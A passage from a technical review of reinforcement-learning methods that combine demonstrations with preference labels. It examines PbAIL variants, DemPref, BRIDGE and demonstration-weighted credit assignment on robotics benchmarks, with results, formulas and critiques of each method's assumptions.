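Luu and colleagues also tried dynamic time warping, an older technique that stretches two sequences to line them up. Scoring the change in progress lowered its success rate on three of the five tasks. Without taking differences, it reached 90.7% on Lift and 72.7% on Square, close to the results with ordered coverage. The order of the stages seems to matter most in Transport and Tool Hang, where time warping reached at most 45.3% and 31.3%.

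Luu and colleagues also trained policies in the same way on labels from a simulated annotator. The policies trained on automatic labels did about as well on Lift, Can and Square, with one exception on Square, and better on Transport and Tool Hang. The true reward is sparse in those last two tasks, so it is nearly the same for most pairs of clips and gives the simulated annotator little basis for choosing between them. A person could often see which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding, so this result doesn't show that the automatic labels are better than human ones.

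Raising the threshold removes doubtful pairs, which makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. At 0.95, the remaining labels agreed almost perfectly with the true reward, but there were so few that performance dropped sharply. Performance was best at 0.6, where some labels were wrong but there were many more of them.

In one test, Luu and colleagues removed all demonstrations from the training pairs, so that rollouts were compared only with each other, and used the demonstrations only to measure progress. Success still rose to 64.7% on Can and 51.3% on Square, but on Lift it fell to 32.7%, below the starting level. With 40 demonstrations in the pairs, success on Lift was 95.3%. The gain on Lift therefore depends on pairs that include demonstrations, and the demonstration is probably preferred in most of those. A fixed rule that always prefers the demonstration might do just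 as well on this task. Luu and colleagues did not test such a rule, although it would only have required changing the labels, so their results don't show how much the agent gains when its rollouts can be preferred over demonstrations.

The method also depends heavily on the vision network. Replacing it with a general-purpose one, SigLIP2, lowered the success rate on Square from 72.0% to 42.7%, barely above the starting level. Luu and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, along with trouble when objects block the camera's view. They also assume that progress is mostly steady. If a robot has to put a part down and pick it up differently, the method may score this necessary step back as a failure.

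In a further experiment, they fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model with three billion parameters, on ten household tasks, with five demonstrations and 20 rollouts per task. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Cloning the demonstrations and successful rollouts reached only 64.8%, even though it had access to the simulator's record of which rollouts succeeded. Neither method learned to put two moka pots on a stove. All 20 rollouts of that task had failed, and choosing the better of two clips can't help much if the policy never does the crucial part of the task.

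The method avoids the error of ranking behaviour by its source, but it assumes that good behaviour passes through the demonstrated stages in order. It would still undervalue the tunnel in Breakout, because a clip of the ball behind the wall matches no demonstration and would show little progress.

### Ranking by success or failure

If the outcome of each recorded attempt is known, the preference label can depend on that instead. In *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) study sparse-reward tasks in the offline setting, where the agent can't try anything out during training. The usual approach trains a critic on the recordings, but a critic with little data on some situation can overestimate the return there, and the policy then learns to seek that situation out. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by training the policy with contrastive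 preference learning, without a critic. They rank successful demonstrations above both failures from the same dataset and synthetic behaviour that the system generates outside the range of the data.

Plain PbAIL always labels the recording as the winner, so it pulls the agent towards the average of its recordings, including the bad ones. Comparisons with recorded failures avoid this error by labelling the bad recording as the loser. However, the outcome is a coarse label, because a failed attempt can contain an excellent grasp before a slip, and a successful one can contain a lot of fumbling. The comparisons have to be varied enough for these mislabelled steps to cancel out.

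The generated behaviour serves much the same purpose as virtual preferences do on Pusher, since it provides training data from outside the recordings. It also always loses the comparison, so this part of the method still uses a fixed label. The label will be wrong if some unrecorded behaviour is better than the demonstrations. That matters less for an offline learner, which cannot find out whether an untried behaviour works. The pessimistic algorithms of Ren and Xie avoid unfamiliar behaviour for the same reason. If an agent can explore, penalising unfamiliar behaviour would discourage it from making useful discoveries.

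Qiu and colleagues report that on difficult sparse-reward benchmarks, their method learned faster than the best earlier methods and performed substantially better at the end of training. The benchmarks were offline, so the result supports the rule in the setting where its mistakes do the least harm.

### Fitting one reward to demonstrations and preferences

Demonstrations can also inform a reward function without appearing in any labelled pair. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) look for a single reward function that predicts annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry model and also produces a policy likely to take the demonstrated actions. The policy is partly random, so it usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones. A demonstration with a few mistakes is therefore less probable under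 this policy, but not impossible.

There are no virtual preferences in this objective, but something very similar appears in its gradient. Li and colleagues prove that the demonstrations change the reward's parameters in the direction

average gradient of R(demonstration) − average gradient of R(agent's trajectory),

where R is the learned return and the agent follows the best policy for the current reward. Training thus raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the agent's behaviour, as in adversarial imitation.

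The difference from PbAIL's fixed label appears when the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrations. The two averages then cancel, whatever the reward is, and only the annotators' comparisons change it. PbAIL's virtual loss would keep flattening the reward, because every kind of step wins as often as it loses. But if the agent overtakes the demonstrations, Li and colleagues' method also lowers the reward for the agent's better behaviour. The reward can still reverse unless the annotators' comparisons outweigh this effect. The user sets the balance with a coefficient.

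A case with only two possible trajectories, A and B, shows how the method combines demonstrations and comparisons. If its coefficient reflects the amount of data in each source, the method pools the counts. With 100 demonstrations, 80 of them showing A, and ten comparisons, of which A wins three, the policy chooses A with probability 83/110, or about 75%. The usual sequence is to imitate the demonstrations first and then train on a reward learned from the comparisons. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, this amounts to learning two separate rewards and adding them. The policy would then choose A with probability 63%, because the ten comparisons get as much influence as the 100 demonstrations.

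Pooling makes sense if both sources are about equally accurate, because the larger one should then get more weight. But offline data often consist of many mediocre recordings and a few careful comparisons. In that case, pooling gives most of the influence to the worse source.

Li and colleagues mainly study language models, but they also tested the method on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. The demonstrations came from a well-trained soft actor-critic agent, and the recordings compared in the preferences came from earlier stages of its training. On Hopper, the average return was 3,560 for the demonstrations, 3,025 for the preferred recordings and 2,345 for the rejected ones.

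Over three runs per task, the joint method outperformed two competitors, although it started from a random policy and they started from a cloned one. One competitor learned a reward from the comparisons and then trained on that reward, but did not improve on the cloned policy. The other learned a policy directly from the comparisons.

Distribution shift again seems to explain the first competitor's failure. Its reward network was never trained on the agent's behaviour, while the joint method compared the demonstrations with that behaviour at every update. The experiment can't show whether the joint method works with poor demonstrations, because the demonstrations were the best data available on every task, so raising their reward was nearly always right.

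### Demonstrations as a first guess

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) gives good reasons not to trust even a skilled demonstrator completely. People don't always want a robot to behave as they do. For example, earlier research found that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. A robot arm with many joints is also awkward to steer, so the demonstration may not show what the person intended.

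Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations only to make a first guess at the reward. It assumes that the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to an obstacle, so only the weights w are unknown. If Φ is the list of feature values for the demonstration, the method gives each possible w an initial probability proportional to

exp(β · w·Φ),

where β expresses how much the method trusts the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration's return is 0.8 under one set of weights and 0.3 under another. With β = 2, the first set starts out 2.7 times as likely as the second. With β = 0.2, it is only 1.1 times as likely. Either way, the person's later answers can reverse the order. (The formula favours weights that give the demonstration a high return, without checking whether other trajectories would get an even higher one, so it is only a rough guide.)

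The system then computes two new trajectories that should be informative to compare, and the person ranks them together with the demonstration. If a new trajectory ranks first, it replaces the demonstration in the next round. The standard of comparison therefore rises, as in PAIL, but here a person always decides whether a new trajectory beats the demonstration.

In simulations, DemPref needed fewer questions than a standard method that learns only from comparisons. In a study with 15 participants and a real seven-jointed arm, people took about 30 minutes to train the robot to reach for a target. They rated the result as more successful than that of a method that used only demonstrations. This efficiency depends on having the right features. If a person cares about something that no feature measures, the robot can't learn it from either demonstrations or answers. DemPref also needs a person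 during training.

#### How much demonstrations can save

In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) analyse a similar idea mathematically. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, clones the demonstrator and then considers only policies that behave similarly to the clone. The permitted distance from the clone shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, but stays large enough that these policies include the demonstrator's with high probability. In each round after that, BRIDGE picks two of these policies, and an annotator compares a trajectory from each.

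They measure the cost of learning by *regret*. In each round, this is the difference between the best policy's score and the average score of the two policies that BRIDGE tried. Over T rounds, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ_min).

Here, γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the demonstrator visits any state-action pair. With 200 rounds, increasing the number of demonstrations from 20 to 2,000 reduces the first term from 21.9 to 4.4 and divides the second by ten. Rare situations weaken the guarantee. If the demonstrator gets into some situation only once in 10,000 runs, the second term is 100 times as large as with γ_min = 1.

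For a fixed number of rounds, the bound falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. This is a modest result, because the theorem assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy. With unlimited demonstrations, cloning would be enough and preferences would add nothing. BRIDGE never lowers the reward of behaviour for being unlike the demonstrations, so the reward can't reverse as it can in PbAIL. But it excludes such behaviour from the search altogether, which is worse if the demonstrator is not the best, because more demonstrations would then narrow the search around an inferior policy.

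Macuglia and colleagues tested how errors in the demonstrations affect the set of permitted policies in a small grid world. With 1,000 correct trajectories, only 8% of the candidate policies remained in the set. When they replaced 10% of the demonstrated actions with random ones, 66% remained, and 95% remained when they replaced 20%. Random mistakes therefore made the demonstrations less useful without ruling out many policies. A systematic flaw, such as taking the same unnecessary detour every time, could be more harmful. The data would look precise, and the set would shrink to policies close to that detour.

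BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or online preferences alone on the two continuous control tasks, Reacher and Ant, over 20 runs. But the continuous version is much simpler than the one in the theorem. It selects from copies of the cloned policy that have different amounts of random noise added to the network's parameters. The experiments therefore test how well comparisons can identify a good copy, and provide little evidence about learning a skill that the demonstrator lacks. On Reacher, setting the permitted distance too small excluded the good candidates, and the regret persisted.

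### Using a demonstration to find the decisive steps

A comparison constrains the total rewards of two clips but leaves the rewards of single steps largely undetermined. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a demonstration to narrow down these step rewards. People or simulated annotators provide all the labels, and the demonstration determines only how much each step counts.

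For each step t of a labelled clip, the system finds the most similar state-action pair in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ to it. The weight of the step is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ / τ) / Σ exp(−d / τ),

where the sum runs over all steps in the clip, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. The Bradley–Terry model then compares the weighted sums of the rewards. If a clip has three steps at distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0, and τ is 0.7, the weights are 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05. If the clip wins, training mainly raises the reward of the first step, which looks most like the demonstration.

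The same weights apply if the clip loses, which could penalize good steps. If a robot grasps a lid exactly as the demonstrator did and then drops it, the grasp receives most of the penalty. The method relies on such steps appearing more often in winning clips than in losing ones. That should usually be true, but it depends on which clips the annotator sees.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight manipulation tasks from Meta-World with one demonstration. They also tested a fixed rule that adds artificial pairs in which the demonstration is always labeled as better than another recording. Virtual preferences use the same fixed label but compare the demonstration with a learning agent's behavior. The table shows success rates in percent, with 200 labels from a simulated annotator and five runs per task.

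| Task | Annotator's labels only | With "demonstration wins" pairs | With demonstration-based weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unplug a peg | 28.4 | 24.0 | 63.2 |
| Close a box | 2.0 | 11.6 | 41.2 |
| Sweep | 23.2 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| Sweep into a hole | 24.8 | 43.2 | 64.4 |
| Pull a handle | 27.4 | 46.4 | 59.0 |
| Turn a dial | 44.0 | 42.4 | 48.4 |
| Open a drawer | 94.8 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| Pull a lever | 95.2 | 58.8 | 98.4 |
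| Average | 42.5 | 44.9 | 68.7 |

The fixed rule improved four tasks by about 10 to 19 points, made little difference to three, and lowered lever pulling from 95.2% to 58.8%. The annotator's labels alone were enough to learn lever pulling almost perfectly, so the recordings must contain plenty of useful behaviour. A rule that ranks all recorded behaviour below the demonstration would penalise the useful parts, which could explain the drop, though Gao and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The weights used the same demonstration and caused no such drop.

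The fixed rule averaged 47.2% with 100 labels, slightly more than with 200. Gao and colleagues suggest that the artificial pairs conflict with the annotator's labels, and that the conflict gets worse with more labels. But the average without artificial pairs also fell, from 45.2% to 42.5%, so the fixed rule's drop is not good evidence of a conflict. The results also often varied by more than ten points between runs. Only the weighted method improved with more labels, from 62.1% to 68.7%.

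It also outperformed the fixed rule on two tasks with 200 labels from experienced human annotators. It closed the box in 56.4% of attempts, compared with 2.0% for the fixed rule, and swept the object into the hole in 70.0%, compared with 40.4%. This is encouraging because PbAIL did much worse with human labels than with simulated ones, though the tasks and recordings were different.

The method assumes that the decisive moments of a task resemble some moment in the demonstration. If a clip succeeds in a way the demonstrator never tried, all its steps are far from the demonstration, and the weights may barely reflect what made it succeed. Gao and colleagues also trained every policy offline, using only recorded behaviour. An agent that explored with their reward function could still have the problem seen in Pusher, because the weights apply only to labelled clips.
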